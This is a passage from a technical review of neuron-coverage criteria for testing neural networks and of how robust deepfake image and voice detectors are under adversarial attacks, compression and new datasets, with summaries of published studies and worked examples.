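Aiming for coverage does not necessarily produce variety. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture containing a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons. Adding a picture of a stop sign on an empty road would not increase coverage, so the search does not select for one.

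### Test sets of different sizes

Testing coverage as a measure requires comparing test sets, and their size can distort the comparison. Suppose that about 10% of inputs cause a failure, regardless of which neurons they activate, and a tester has four test sets:

| Test set | Inputs | Coverage | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40% | 11 |
| B | 100 | 44% | 9 |
| C | 1,000 | 70% | 104 |
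| D | 1,000 | 74% | 96 |

Across all four sets, the correlation between coverage and failures is 0.98. But in both the A-B and C-D pairs, the set with higher coverage finds fewer failures. The correlation exists only because larger sets cover more neurons and contain more failures. Inozemtseva and Holmes had found the same confounding by size in tests of ordinary programs.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed that the size of a test set affects its coverage for neural networks too. They started with 5,000 ordinary images for a photograph classifier, which gave a k-multisection coverage of 58.5%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.8%, much as in the DeepGauge experiments. Adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead, a comparison that DeepGauge lacked, raised it to 64.5%, so size alone was enough to explain the rise in this experiment.

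### Test sets of equal size

Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of dataset and network. Six classify images, two steer a car and one recognises spoken words. For each combination and attack, they built 500 test sets of 1,000 inputs by mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and repeated this with sets of 100 and 500 inputs. If coverage rises with the number of failures, the sets with more adversarial inputs should have higher coverage.

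The criteria tested were neuron coverage, four DeepGauge criteria and two versions of surprise coverage. Surprise coverage gives each input a score for how much the activity it causes in one layer differs from the activity the training data caused. It divides the range of scores into 1,000 sections and reports the share of sections that contain a score from the test set, rather than a count of neurons. One version bases the score on probability density and the other on distance.

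The table summarises the rank correlations for sets of 1,000 inputs. Chen and colleagues call a correlation below 0.4 weak. The distance version doesn't apply to the driving networks, so it has fewer results.

| Measure | Correlations of 0.4 or more | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (t = 0.5) | 0 of 29 | −0.86 | 0.34 |
| Top-k (k = 3) | 2 of 29 | −0.98 | 0.53 |
| k-multisection (k = 1,000) | 1 of 29 | −0.99 | 0.58 |
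| Boundary | 3 of 29 | −0.67 | 0.79 |
| Strong activation | 5 of 29 | −0.65 | 0.81 |
| Surprise, density version | 13 of 29 | −0.25 | 0.99 |
| Surprise, distance version | 5 of 25 | −0.74 | 0.78 |

Plain neuron coverage never had more than a weak positive correlation with the share of adversarial inputs, and 17 of its 29 correlations were negative. The most negative, −0.86, came from driving images with altered brightness, where sets with more altered images tended to activate fewer neurons. Replacing the share of adversarial inputs with the share of inputs that the network got wrong gave nearly the same results.

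The density version of surprise coverage did much better, but its results depended heavily on an upper limit on the scores. The limit is needed to exclude irrelevant inputs, and there is no clear rule for setting it. On a digit classifier, the correlations were about 0.91 with the limit at the highest score, but fell to between −0.23 and 0.08 when the team lowered it to leave out the top tenth of scores. On a photograph classifier, the same change moved the correlations from between 0.54 and 0.71 to between −0.83 and −0.86. The adversarial inputs probably had many of the highest scores, so lowering the limit would have removed the sections of the score range that only they could reach.

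Chen and colleagues also built test sets from ordinary inputs alone. No measure reached a correlation of 0.4 with the share of errors on any network, and about three quarters of the correlations weren't statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the small number of errors among ordinary inputs. But even on a network with many errors, coverage would have little to predict, because the sets would hardly differ in how many failures they contain. A classifier that is 71% accurate makes about 286 errors on 1,000 random images, and that number typically varies by only about 14 by chance.

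According to both studies, a tester can't rely on higher neuron coverage to mean more failures. Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about measures that compare a test input with the training data, but Harel-Canada and colleagues didn't test those measures. Nearly all the evidence in both studies comes from inputs produced by an attack or a deliberate alteration, so the results might not hold for failures on ordinary inputs.

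### Saturation and the threshold

Neuron coverage can also reach its maximum long before testing is finished. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) report in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that 25 random inputs can bring it close to 100%. They attribute the finding to Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), who point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training inputs can achieve full coverage. This seems to contradict DeepXplore, where ten random inputs never covered more than 33.1% of the neurons.

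The threshold accounts for most of the difference. Sun and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its value before ReLU is zero or more for at least one input, while DeepXplore's figures require a rescaled output above 0.75. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of their unaltered images at four thresholds, which shows the effect directly:

| Threshold | Average of eight networks | A digit classifier (FCNet5) | A photograph classifier (DenseNet121) |
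|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% | 61.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

A little probability explains why coverage fills up so fast at low thresholds. If a neuron exceeds the threshold for a share p of all inputs, the chance that n random inputs cover it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each input has a probability p = 20% of covering the neuron, 25 inputs cover it with a probability of 99.6%, but with p = 1% the probability is only 22%. The same formula applies to FakeSpotter's threshold, the layer's average output, if a test set's coverage counts every neuron that exceeds the threshold on at least one input. A neuron that exceeds the average for 30% of inputs is almost certain to be covered after 25. Only neurons that rarely or never exceed their layer's average would keep the test set from covering every neuron.

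Sekhon and Fleming's coverage figure for random inputs doesn't fit this explanation. They state that ten random inputs covered an average of 30.5% of the neurons in three digit classifiers at a threshold of 0, yet they also found that two inputs could cover all the neurons of one of these classifiers. The 30.5% is exactly the average of the three figures Pei and colleagues published for the same classifiers at a threshold of 0.75, so the stated threshold is probably a mistake.

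Once coverage reaches 100%, testers can't use it to judge whether further tests add anything. Sekhon and Fleming continued to find failures after that point. A higher activation threshold delays saturation but doesn't by itself make the covered neurons more relevant to failures.

### Finer criteria

Another response is to make coverage harder to achieve by measuring combinations of neurons. Sekhon and Fleming take two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and require the tests to produce all four on/off combinations for each pair among the three. Ten random inputs scored 8.9% on this criterion. After 550 inputs from a guided search, the average was 31%, compared with 98.5% for neuron coverage.

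Sun and colleagues also require evidence that one neuron affects another. In the strictest of their four criteria, two inputs cover a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers if the first neuron switches on or off between the inputs, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron switches too. They adapted the idea from the strict form of code coverage that aviation rules require. On ten small digit classifiers, their program covered 87% to 100% of the neuron pairs, and 6% to 19% of the input pairs it generated contained an adversarial example.

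These criteria fix saturation, but the failures found with them are weak evidence for them. Sun and colleagues' program looks for two inputs that are as similar as possible but make the neurons behave differently, which is close to what an adversarial attack does. Sekhon and Fleming's search directly rewards disagreement between networks, as DeepXplore's does. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this objection in general. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the small regions into which fine criteria divide a network's behaviour. A search aimed at adversarial examples can therefore find them almost anywhere, with or without a coverage goal. Running the same search for the same time without the coverage goal would show how many of the failures are due to the criterion.

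### Coverage as a guide to diversity

The best defence of coverage is Pei and colleagues' argument that the variety of failures matters more than their number. Their experiment with pairs of digits offers some support for this. Low coverage could then indicate that a test set lacks some kinds of input, much as low code coverage points to untested code. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, defend their criterion partly on these grounds. They assess how much the inputs in a test set differ in meaning, taking into account how important the parts of each layer are to the network.

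Neither of the two 2020 studies counted the distinct causes of the failures, so they don't refute this defence. But Harel-Canada and colleagues' results show that it doesn't justify maximising coverage, since a search can raise coverage by turning many different digits into eights. Using coverage to compare existing, realistic test sets avoids that problem.

NeuraL Coverage, introduced in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), is a more recent refinement. It is "layer-wise and distribution-aware", which means that it considers how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed instead of counting neurons one by one. A small example shows what this can add. Two test sets of four inputs produce these outputs in a layer of two neurons:

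- set P: (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1)
- set Q: (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, both sets cover both neurons, so their neuron coverage is the same. A measure of the joint distribution can distinguish them, because the neurons always switch together in P, while Q includes every combination.

Measuring a distribution is difficult because a simple measure such as variance can fall when a test is added. If a neuron's outputs for two tests are 0 and 2, their variance is 1, and adding a third test with an output of 1 lowers it to 2/3. A criterion based simply on variance would therefore rate the larger test set worse, whereas adding a test never lowers neuron coverage. NeuraL Coverage itself remains in dispute, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) reviews it critically and includes new experiments.

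## Whether coverage tracks a model's robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared 100 image classifiers and found almost no link between how much of a network a given test set covers and how robust that network is. Later studies tested whether raising coverage during retraining makes a network more robust, also with mostly negative results. None of this work used forgery detectors or mean neuron coverage.

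### One hundred image classifiers

Dong and colleagues used 14 architectures: three LeNets, four VGGs, four ResNets and three GoogLeNets. They trained all 14 on MNIST digits and all but the LeNets on CIFAR-10, which gave 25 original models. They then attacked each model with three methods (FGSM, JSMA and CW) and retrained it separately on the successful images from each attack, mixed with the ordinary training data. This produced 75 more models.

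The team used eight criteria to measure the coverage of the dataset's ordinary test set on each of the 100 models. These were neuron coverage, four DeepGauge criteria (k-multisection, boundary, strong activation and top-k), the number of top-k combinations, and the density and distance versions of surprise.

The team measured adversarial robustness in two ways. The global Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. For a fully connected layer, one adds up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and takes the largest sum:

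α = max over all neurons of (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

In a simple chain of layers, the network's constant is the product of the layers' constants. The hidden neurons of the small network in the first section have weights of (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The absolute values of these weights sum to 2, 2 and 1, and the layer's constant is the largest sum, 2. The output neuron's weights of 2, −1 and 1 give a constant of 4. The network's constant is therefore 2 × 4 = 8, so changing each input by at most 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.8.

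The CLEVER score estimates how far one can safely change a particular input without changing its label. To compute it, one samples the network's slope at points near the input, estimates the steepest slope from the samples, and divides the output's distance from the decision boundary by that estimate. Input A, (2, 1), has an output of 2.5, and the steepest slope near it is 4 when both values can change at once, so its score would be about 2.5/4 = 0.625. The label holds until both values have changed by 0.75, at (1.25, 1.75), where the output reaches zero. The Lipschitz constant guarantees only 2.5/8 ≈ 0.31, because it is calculated from the worst case in every layer.

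A robust network has a high CLEVER score and a low Lipschitz constant. If coverage increased with robustness, it would correlate positively with the CLEVER score and negatively with the Lipschitz constant.

### The correlations

Dong and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time:

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A pair of models agrees if the one with the higher coverage also has the higher robustness figure. The 56 digit models form 1,540 pairs, and the 44 CIFAR-10 models form 946.

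Neuron coverage had a τ between −0.16 and −0.29 with the CLEVER scores, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant on either dataset. If there are no ties, a τ of −0.29 means that the model with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 65% of pairs. On the digits, none of the other criteria correlated significantly with either robustness measure. On CIFAR-10, k-multisection coverage, top-k coverage and the density version of surprise correlated negatively with CLEVER. Only strong activation coverage had a positive correlation, which was below 0.4 and which the team classes as low.

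Dong and colleagues call the negative result for neuron coverage "unexpected" and note that it is weak. It may be due to chance. With 56 independent models, τ normally has to be about 0.18 from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and with 44 models about 0.20, so −0.16 would not be significant. The models also aren't independent, since each original shares its architecture with its three retrained versions. The team calculated 64 correlations, from eight criteria and four robustness figures (three of them versions of CLEVER) on two datasets, and about three of those would be significant by chance.

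The safest conclusion is that coverage indicates very little about which of these models is more robust. The data don't show that high coverage means lower robustness.

### Varying the models instead of the tests

The studies in the previous section kept the network fixed and varied the tests, as did *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which found that significant positive correlations between coverage and faults were rare across 210 combinations of model, criterion and test-set size. Dong and colleagues varied the models and used the same test images for every model on a given dataset. Their correlations can therefore show whether high coverage is a sign of a robust model, but not whether adding tests that cover more of a particular model would reveal more of its weaknesses.

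A correlation across models also can't separate the effect of coverage from the effects of other differences between the models. Suppose two small networks have coverage of 60% and 65% and CLEVER scores of 0.30 and 0.34, while two large networks have coverage of 90% and 95% and scores of 0.10 and 0.14. Within each size, the network with higher coverage is more robust. But in all four pairs that combine a small and a large network, the one with higher coverage is less robust, so τ is (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. Neuron coverage could therefore show a weak negative correlation with robustness, as it does here, even if the two increased together within every architecture.

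Dong and colleagues repeated their analysis for each model family, and the results sometimes changed. GoogLeNet models often showed the opposite correlations to LeNet and VGG models, especially between the properties of the attack images and the gain in robustness from retraining. The team suggests this is because GoogLeNet tends to have more neurons per layer rather than more layers.

The Lipschitz constant is hard to compare across models of different depths because it multiplies over layers. If every layer had a constant of 2, a chain of five layers would have a constant of 32 and a chain of 50 would have one of about 10¹⁵. The deeper network needn't be anywhere near that much easier to fool, so ranking models by this constant may largely amount to ranking them by depth.

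### How architecture changes coverage

Architecture strongly affects coverage even when the test images stay the same. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* measured coverage in ten networks with 5 to 54 layers, using MNIST for the LeNets and CIFAR-10 for the rest. These are the results for eight of them.

| Network | Layers | Neuron coverage, t = 0.45 | Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | k-multisection, k = 1,000 |
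|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 5 | 35.7% | 23.8% | 60.2% |
| LeNet-4 | 6 | 65.9% | 59.4% | 54.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 7 | 77.1% | 67.1% | 59.1% |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 82.5% | 48.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 83.2% | 45.8% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 97.3% | 75.4% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 95.1% | 71.8% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 54 | 98.0% | 58.9% | 82.0% |

Neuron coverage doesn't consistently fall as depth increases in the paper's figures, although the paper concludes that it does. In the LeNets, coverage rises with depth at every threshold. The deeper LeNets have extra fully connected layers, so the rise may be due to the kind of neuron added rather than to depth itself. Among the three ResNets, the deepest has the highest coverage at a threshold of 0.45 and the lowest at 0.75, so their ranking depends on the threshold chosen.

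The criteria also rank architectures differently. ResNets have higher neuron coverage than VGGs at both thresholds in the table, but VGGs have higher k-multisection coverage. The paper's top-k figures are harder to use because some of them can't be shares of neurons. For LeNet-1, the figure falls from 96% to 29% as k rises from 5 to 35, but a share of neurons couldn't fall, because any neuron among the top five is also among the top 35.

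The contrast between changing the tests and changing the network is greatest for a criterion that uses pairs of neurons, which Sun and colleagues adapted from aviation software. In the version based on changes in the size of both neurons' outputs, 100 digit images covered 100% of LeNet-1, 67% of LeNet-4 and 15% of LeNet-5. Using 6,400 images raised LeNet-5's coverage by less than one percentage point.

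The paper doesn't measure robustness, so it can't show whether architectures with higher coverage are more or less robust. But it gives a good reason not to treat a difference in coverage between two architectures as a difference in how well they were tested. A fairer comparison would use networks with the same architecture but different training.

### Whether gains in coverage predict gains in robustness

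Retraining allows a comparison closer to this. For each retrained model, Dong and colleagues calculated how much its robustness had changed from the original's and how much the attack images raised coverage when added to the ordinary test set. If coverage is a useful guide to retraining, the attack images that raise coverage most should bring the largest gains in robustness.

The study found no evidence that robustness rises with coverage. The only significant correlation was negative, between the gain in top-k coverage and the gain in CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10.

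Retraining may still have made the models more robust, but the gain in coverage didn't predict by how much. The number of attack images also varied, because the team kept only the successful ones. JSMA succeeded on 25% of attempts against VGG models on digits, while FGSM succeeded on 94% against LeNets. Larger sets should raise coverage more and also give the network more training data, which would tend to produce a positive correlation between coverage gains and robustness gains, but none appeared.

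Some of the variation in robustness scores was predictable, though not from coverage. On CIFAR-10, the gains in CLEVER scores had moderate positive correlations with two measures of how retraining changed the model's ordinary classification performance, so the scores were not too noisy for anything to predict them.

In the conference version of the study, *An Empirical Study on Correlation between Coverage and Robustness*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that the attacks produce pixel values with decimals, while ordinary image files store whole numbers. Rounding can undo an attack, so some of the images might not fool the network once they are saved as files.

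### Raising the coverage of the training data

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, deliberately raised the training-set coverage of eight image classifiers: three LeNets for MNIST, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and three convolutional networks for photographs of house numbers. They generated a large pool of adversarial images and added to the training set the 250 that raised its coverage most. They did this ten times, retrained the model on each of the ten enlarged sets, and measured how well the resulting models withstood attack.

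Yan and colleagues found no steady improvement in robustness across the ten models. By analogy with ordinary software, each model should have been more robust than the one before, because a developer who writes tests for uncovered code and fixes the bugs they reveal usually ends up with a better program. The researchers compared the coverage criteria with eleven measures of attack, including how often the network was wrong, how large a change the attack needed and whether the attack survived blurring. All the correlations were between −0.4 and 0.4.

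The experiment's design made an effect hard to detect. At thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, neuron coverage was already 100% before the team added any images, and some other criteria started above 98%. The team also added only 2,500 images, about 4% of the size of the 60,000-image MNIST training set. Adding more images, starting from lower coverage, might have made more difference.

### Coverage-driven and gradient-based tests

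Yan and colleagues also compared two ways of generating tests. DeepHunter, the coverage-driven program, applies preset changes to an image, such as blur, noise, rotation or a change in brightness. It uses coverage to select which altered images to alter further, and discards any image that differs too much from the original.

The gradient-based method was PGD, which starts with a small random change to the image, then repeatedly shifts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. After each step, it caps each pixel's total change from its original value at the permitted limit.

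PGD was better at finding images that made the networks fail. Coverage-guided methods usually needed larger, visible changes, and images that fooled a network didn't necessarily raise its coverage. PGD's advantage is expected, because it searches directly for errors while DeepHunter tries to increase coverage. The two programs also make different kinds of changes, and DeepHunter has a looser limit on their size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of coverage.

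The team retrained the network on training data mixed with images from DeepXplore and a program guided by surprise. It compared this with adversarial training, which creates new PGD images throughout training to exploit the network's current weaknesses.

| Retraining method | Against coverage-guided changes | Against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided images | More robust to the method used in retraining | Not robust |
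| PGD adversarial training | Not robust | More robust |

Each method helped only against the kind of change it used, so coverage-guided tests can be useful in retraining, but the benefit is narrow. Many of the changes these tests make, such as blur and altered brightness, also result from ordinary processing, so the result also supports treating perturbation robustness and adversarial robustness separately.

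### The 2022 replication

Yang and colleagues repeated these comparisons and extended them with a larger model, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests, including FGSM. They also made the retraining procedure more like normal development. They confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones at uncovering errors and at making models more robust.

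Yang and colleagues also examined why adversarial training with gradient-based methods doesn't fix the errors that coverage-driven tests find. Yan and colleagues had attributed this to the types of change: PGD adjusts pixel values smoothly, whereas DeepHunter can also make non-differentiable changes. Yang and colleagues therefore restricted the coverage-driven method to differentiable changes. Adversarial training still didn't fix the errors, so the difference in types of change can't be the whole explanation.

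There is still a modest case for coverage-driven tools, because they find errors that a standard defence leaves in place, even if they find fewer errors overall. But the coverage feedback may not be the reason they find these errors, since random blurring and brightening might uncover much the same ones.

Work described in the survey by Guo and colleagues also found only weak correlations between coverage and fairness, meaning whether a model treats different groups and similar individuals alike.

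### From image classifiers to forgery detectors

The networks in all these studies were image classifiers, mostly for digits, house numbers or small photographs of ten kinds of object, and none was a forgery detector. The studies didn't test MNC either. The closest criterion they used was plain neuron coverage, which lacks MNC's separate threshold for each layer. The results are therefore only indirect reason to doubt that MNC would indicate robustness.

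The results may not carry over to FakeSpotter, partly because it counts neurons in a face-recognition network but uses a separate small classifier to decide whether an image is fake. In the studies above, the researchers counted neurons in the same network that made the errors. A high CLEVER score for the face-recognition network would mean that small changes to a photograph rarely change whom the network recognises. The small classifier could still be easily fooled, because it uses the neuron counts and ignores the identity.

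The counts also make the Lipschitz constant unusable for the complete detector. With a threshold of 1.5, a neuron adds 1 to its layer's count whether its output rises from 1.49 to 1.51 or only from 1.4999 to 1.5001. Because an arbitrarily small change in output can change the count by 1, there is no finite limit on how fast the count can change. One could still calculate a constant for the face-recognition network or the small classifier, but not for the counting step between them.

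Retraining is another difficulty because it changes the neurons' outputs and therefore MNC's thresholds. Uniformly rescaling a layer also shifts its threshold, so MNC could stay stable after retraining even if the network changed a lot. Comparing counts from before and after retraining would require deciding whether to keep the old thresholds.

The studies also measure different types of robustness. CLEVER, the Lipschitz constant and PGD all concern adversarial changes, while FakeSpotter's robustness test covered only ordinary image processing. None of the studies in this section tested anything like generalization to new generators, a problem specific to forgery detection.

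Researchers could test this directly by training many detectors like FakeSpotter, using the same face-recognition architecture but separate training runs. They would run the same faces through every detector and calculate two figures: the share of neurons that exceed the layer averages on at least one face, and the average share that do so per face. They could then check whether either figure predicted how much accuracy each detector lost under compression, under attack or on an unfamiliar generator. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test.

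## Forgery detectors under deliberate attack and on new generators

Researchers measure a detector's robustness by altering forgeries, or by taking them from unfamiliar sources, and checking how much worse the detector does. In recent tests, several detectors that did well on ordinary files did worse than chance under attack. MNC doesn't measure robustness, because two faces can have the same MNC in a layer even though a small change to each picture could alter one count and not the other.

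### How far a count can move

A neuron changes state only if its output crosses the layer's threshold. Whether a small change to the input can cause this depends on how far the output is from the threshold and how quickly it changes with the input.

The Lipschitz constant limits the speed. Let x be the original input and x′ an altered one in which no value has changed by more than ε. A layer has Lipschitz constant K if, for every neuron n in it and every such pair of inputs,

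|out(n, x′) − out(n, x)| ≤ K × ε

A neuron whose output is further than K × ε from the threshold ξ(l) can't cross it. The number of neurons above the layer's average, which is the MNC, can therefore change by at most the number of neurons close enough to cross:

|MNC(l, x′) − MNC(l, x)| ≤ |{n in N : |out(n, x) − ξ(l)| ≤ K × ε}|

For example, suppose the threshold is 1.5 and K × ε is 0.6. Face A is from the earlier worked example, and face D is new.

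| | Outputs | Distances from 1.5 | MNC | Neurons that can cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | (0, 2, 1, 4) | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Face D | (0, 3, 0, 4) | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 2 | 0 |

No change of this size can alter face D's count, but face A's count can change. If its second output falls to 1.4, the count drops to 1, and if its third rises to 1.6, the count rises to 3. If both happen, the count is still 2, although the active neurons are now the third and fourth instead of the second and fourth. The count can therefore change by only one here, which is less than the limit of two.

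The number of neurons near the threshold is more informative than the MNC, but it is only an upper limit. All the neurons respond to the same input, so their sums can't change independently. In the small network from the first section, neurons 1 and 2 compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and no change to the input can raise both sums. The limit is also likely to be useless for a deep network, where K can be so large that every neuron counts as near the threshold, even for a tiny change to the picture.

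FakeSpotter's classifier receives only the counts from each layer, so its verdict can't change unless a count does. The verdict can also stay the same when counts change. Suppose a simple classifier labels a face "fake" when the counts of two layers add up to more than 10. A face with counts of 9 and 8 keeps that label even if six of the counted neurons switch off, while a face with counts of 6 and 5 loses it if one does.

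A stable verdict can also be wrong. If a detector labels every file "real", its output never changes under attack, but it catches no forgeries. Tests of robustness therefore have to measure errors.

### Face detectors under attack

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five face-forgery detectors: Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM. They trained all five on FaceForensics++, then attacked them with PGD, FGSM and FPBA, an attack designed to fool deepfake detectors. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 9 on a scale of 255.

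The benchmark varies the detector architecture and the image dataset that the opponent uses. In the easiest case for the opponent, the altered images are made for the same detector architecture and come from the dataset the detector trained on. In the harder cases, the opponent uses a different architecture, images from another dataset (Celeb-DF v2), or both. The table gives the share of altered images that the detectors got wrong, averaged over detectors and attacks. The last three columns are for detectors retrained on a mix of 80% ordinary and 20% attacked images.

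| Opponent's architecture and images | No retraining | Retrained on PGD | Retrained on all three attacks | Retrained on all three attacks, made with all five architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, familiar dataset | 85.7% | 20.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Different architecture, familiar dataset | 68.7% | 34.2% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Same architecture, unfamiliar dataset | 53.0% | 58.4% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
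| Different architecture, unfamiliar dataset | 55.8% | 59.9% | 60.8% | 57.0% |

On the familiar dataset, retraining helped a lot, and using several architectures to make the training images helped most against an opponent who didn't have the detector's architecture. On the unfamiliar dataset, these three kinds of retraining made the detectors slightly worse under attack, but retraining on FPBA alone lowered the error to 47.5% when the opponent had the same architecture as the detector.

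The 1.1% figure probably overstates how robust the retrained detectors are. Serrano and colleagues made the altered images using the original detectors and tested the retrained detectors on those same images, so they never attacked the retrained detectors directly. An attacker with access to a retrained detector might fool it much more often.

The results on the unfamiliar dataset are also hard to interpret. The error rate includes images that a detector would have got wrong without any attack, and random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Even on unaltered images, the detectors' average AUC was 95.4% on FaceForensics++ but only 79.8% on Celeb-DF v2. An error rate of 53% may therefore be due as much to the new dataset as to the attack. The opponent's detectors were all trained on FaceForensics++, so the benchmark doesn't test an opponent who lacks the right training data.

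Retraining on one attack gave only partial protection against the others. After retraining on PGD, the detectors got 0.1% of PGD images wrong on average, but about 31% of FGSM images and 30% of FPBA images. Yan and colleagues found the same narrow benefit for ordinary image classifiers.

Retraining hardly affected performance on unaltered familiar images, where AUC stayed between 94.3% and 95.5%. On unaltered images from Celeb-DF v2, AUC rose to between 81.7% and 82.9%. So retraining could improve generalization a little while making the detector more vulnerable to attacks on unfamiliar images.

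An older experiment shows even more clearly that a detector can have one kind of robustness without the other. In *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection via Adversarial Feature Similarity Learning*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained five detectors on three of the four forgery types in FaceForensics++ and tested them on the fourth. The table shows AUC averaged over the four choices of the omitted type.

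| Detector | No attack | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| RealForensics | 91.5% | 1.1% |
| FTCN | 91.5% | 1.6% |
| LipForensics | 90.4% | 2.2% |
| Patch-based | 77.0% | 3.1% |
| Xception | 73.0% | 1.7% |

The first three generalized well to a new type of forgery within the same dataset, but this did not protect them against PGD. An AUC near zero means the detector gives almost every real video a higher forgery score than almost every fake one, which is far worse than guessing.

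Standard adversarial training brought RealForensics back up to 73.5% under PGD. Khan and colleagues' method, which trains the detector to represent a video and its attacked copy similarly, reached 80.8%. However, it lowered AUC on unattacked videos from 91.5% to 89.7%.

Attackers can also succeed without seeing inside a detector. In tests with *DEEPFAKER* (2024), a platform for comparing face forgeries and detectors, forgeries altered to evade detection fooled every commercial cloud service about 70% of the time. Laboratory detectors withstood attacks developed on other detectors better than the commercial services did.

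Architecture seems to affect robustness too. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Fake-Video Detectors Under Adversarial Perturbations*, a summary of a master's thesis, detectors that use ordinary convolutional networks on single frames failed under all four attacks. Vision transformers, which compare patches of the video with one another, were the most stable. FakeSpotter takes its counts from ResNet50, one of these weaker convolutional networks, but it classifies the counts instead of using the network's own output, so we can't assume it would fail in the same way.

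### Voice detectors under attack

Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, compared twelve voice detectors on five datasets. Six detectors use the raw sound wave and six use a spectrogram, a picture of a recording's frequencies over time. All twelve were trained on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, but not on the other two datasets, ASVspoof 2024 and WaveFake.

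Four of the changes in the table are general alterations to the sound, and the last four are attacks that search for a change that will fool the detector. Uddin and colleagues don't state outright how much the attacker knows about each detector.

| Change | AUC, raw sound | AUC, spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Shifted pitch | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Filtering | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Added noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
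| Fewer loudness levels | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| PGD | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| CW | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

Even the general alterations brought most detectors close to chance. Some of these alterations were severe, such as pitch shifts of up to 12 semitones, or an octave. DeepSonar's developers had found speech hard to understand when shifted by more than two semitones. The averages therefore include recordings that a listener would immediately recognize as altered.

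The spectrogram figures need some caution because many of them can't be right. At the threshold where both error rates equal e, a share 1 − e of the fakes score above the threshold and a share 1 − e of the real recordings score below it. Every such fake outranks every such real recording, so

AUC ≥ (1 − e)²

The paper reports an equal error rate of 0.21 and an AUC of 0.57 for one spectrogram detector under CW, but an equal error rate of 0.21 implies an AUC of at least 0.62. On ASVspoof 2024, each of the six spectrogram detectors has the same equal error rate and AUC under all four attacks, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The raw-sound figures have far fewer problems of this kind, and their fall from 0.75 to 0.09 under PGD is the more reliable result.

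Uddin and colleagues then retrained four of the best detectors on altered recordings. The two raw-sound detectors had averaged 0.81 on unaltered recordings and 0.63 over the eight changes, and they reached 0.76 after retraining. The two spectrogram detectors had averaged 0.89 on unaltered recordings and 0.41 over the eight changes, and they reached 0.83. This looks like a large recovery, but the doubts about the spectrogram results also apply to the 0.83, and the paper doesn't break down the recovery by attack.

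Even without an attack, the detectors performed unevenly on the two unfamiliar datasets. On WaveFake, the average AUC was 0.94 for spectrogram detectors and 0.65 for raw-sound detectors. On ASVspoof 2024, it was only 0.62 for spectrogram detectors and 0.58 for raw-sound detectors. The paper nevertheless concludes that the detectors generalize well to both datasets.

### Compression, blur and resizing

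Ordinary processing usually harms detectors less than an attack does, but the amount depends on the detector and the test. *Frequency-Aware Robustness Analysis of Deepfake Detection Models* (Xu, 2026) cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which 18 detectors lost an average of 18.7% of their AUC on compressed social-media images. FakeSpotter's average loss was smaller, at less than 3.77%, but the images and the strength of the changes were different.

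Xu's own experiment applied compression, blur and resizing to images for three detectors: ResNet50, a slimmed-down Xception, and FreqNet, which also analyses the frequencies in an image. The experiment measured how far each detector's score moved, using

Δ = logit(p) − logit(p′)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of forgery that the detector gives before and after the change, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). In 99.7% of cases, Δ was smaller than 0.1 in either direction. A shift of 0.1 would move a probability of 50% only to 47.5% or 52.5%. Blur moved the scores about 30 times as much as compression did, and ResNet50 was the most stable of the three.

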